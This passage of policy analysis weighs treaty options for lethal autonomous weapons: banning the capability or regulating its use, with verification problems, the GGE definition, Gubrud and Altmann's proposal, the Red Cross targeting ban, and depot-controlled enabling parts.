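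The effect of a ban on capability depends on what "can" means. The expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. If "can" refers to current settings, a drone with engagement disabled is legal until someone changes the setting, so the ban works almost like a rule on use. If "can" includes anything a changed setting would allow, the drone is already illegal, but its owner can easily get around the ban by deleting the engage function and keeping a copy on a memory stick that takes five minutes to load.

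Negotiators could borrow the SALT II rule and treat every armed drone with a suitable computer as autonomous unless it has a visible difference that prevents autonomous firing. That would close the loophole, but it would also ban a large share of the drones Ukraine flies under human control, and a government at war would not sign it.

A ban on capability still has advantages that don't depend on inspectors. Existing law mostly covers how armed forces use weapons, whereas a new treaty could also cover development and production, as Human Rights Watch (2020) argues. A company could not openly advertise the banned function, an engineer could cite the law in refusing to write it, and a ministry would have to hide its budget. These constraints would apply before the drone had killed anybody. They would be strongest on governments that respect their own courts, which would give less scrupulous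 governments an advantage.

A rule on use allows drones with target engagement disabled and judges each attack. It suits the technology better than a ban on the function, because sealed records can show whether a person approved a shot, but no inspection can show that a function is missing. The rule would be under most strain at the start of a war, when the state that enables the function first gains most. If each side expects the other to enable it, each has a reason not to wait. Checking records a year later would not ease that fear, though it could still restrain a government that cared about its reputation or alliances.

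Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty that would forbid states to develop, produce or hold weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets autonomously, with exceptions for some close defences. Because they consider it virtually impossible to prove that software lacks this capability, they would enforce the ban largely through records of use. A state that built a drone with its autonomous attack function switched off would already be violating the treaty, but would probably be caught only after switching the function on.

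The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would also be hard to verify, because compliance again depends on software. A drone that hunts trucks compares what it sees with stored target profiles. Adding a file with a profile for people could make a legal drone illegal within hours, with no change to its airframe or engage function. Investigators would at least know which attacks to ask about, since a strike on someone walking alone across a field is unlikely to have been meant for a truck.

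Negotiators could also regulate the switch that enables firing, borrowing from the bomber treaties the idea of making restoration slow. A treaty might let a state keep the engage function if enabling it required a part that only a depot can fit and the glass box logged every change. A rival that watched the depots would then have days or weeks of warning. Engineers would have to design a part that field workshops could not copy, which is difficult, and someone would have to inspect the depots. Armed forces would have a more basic objection, because on a jammed front they might want to remove the human from firing decisions within minutes.
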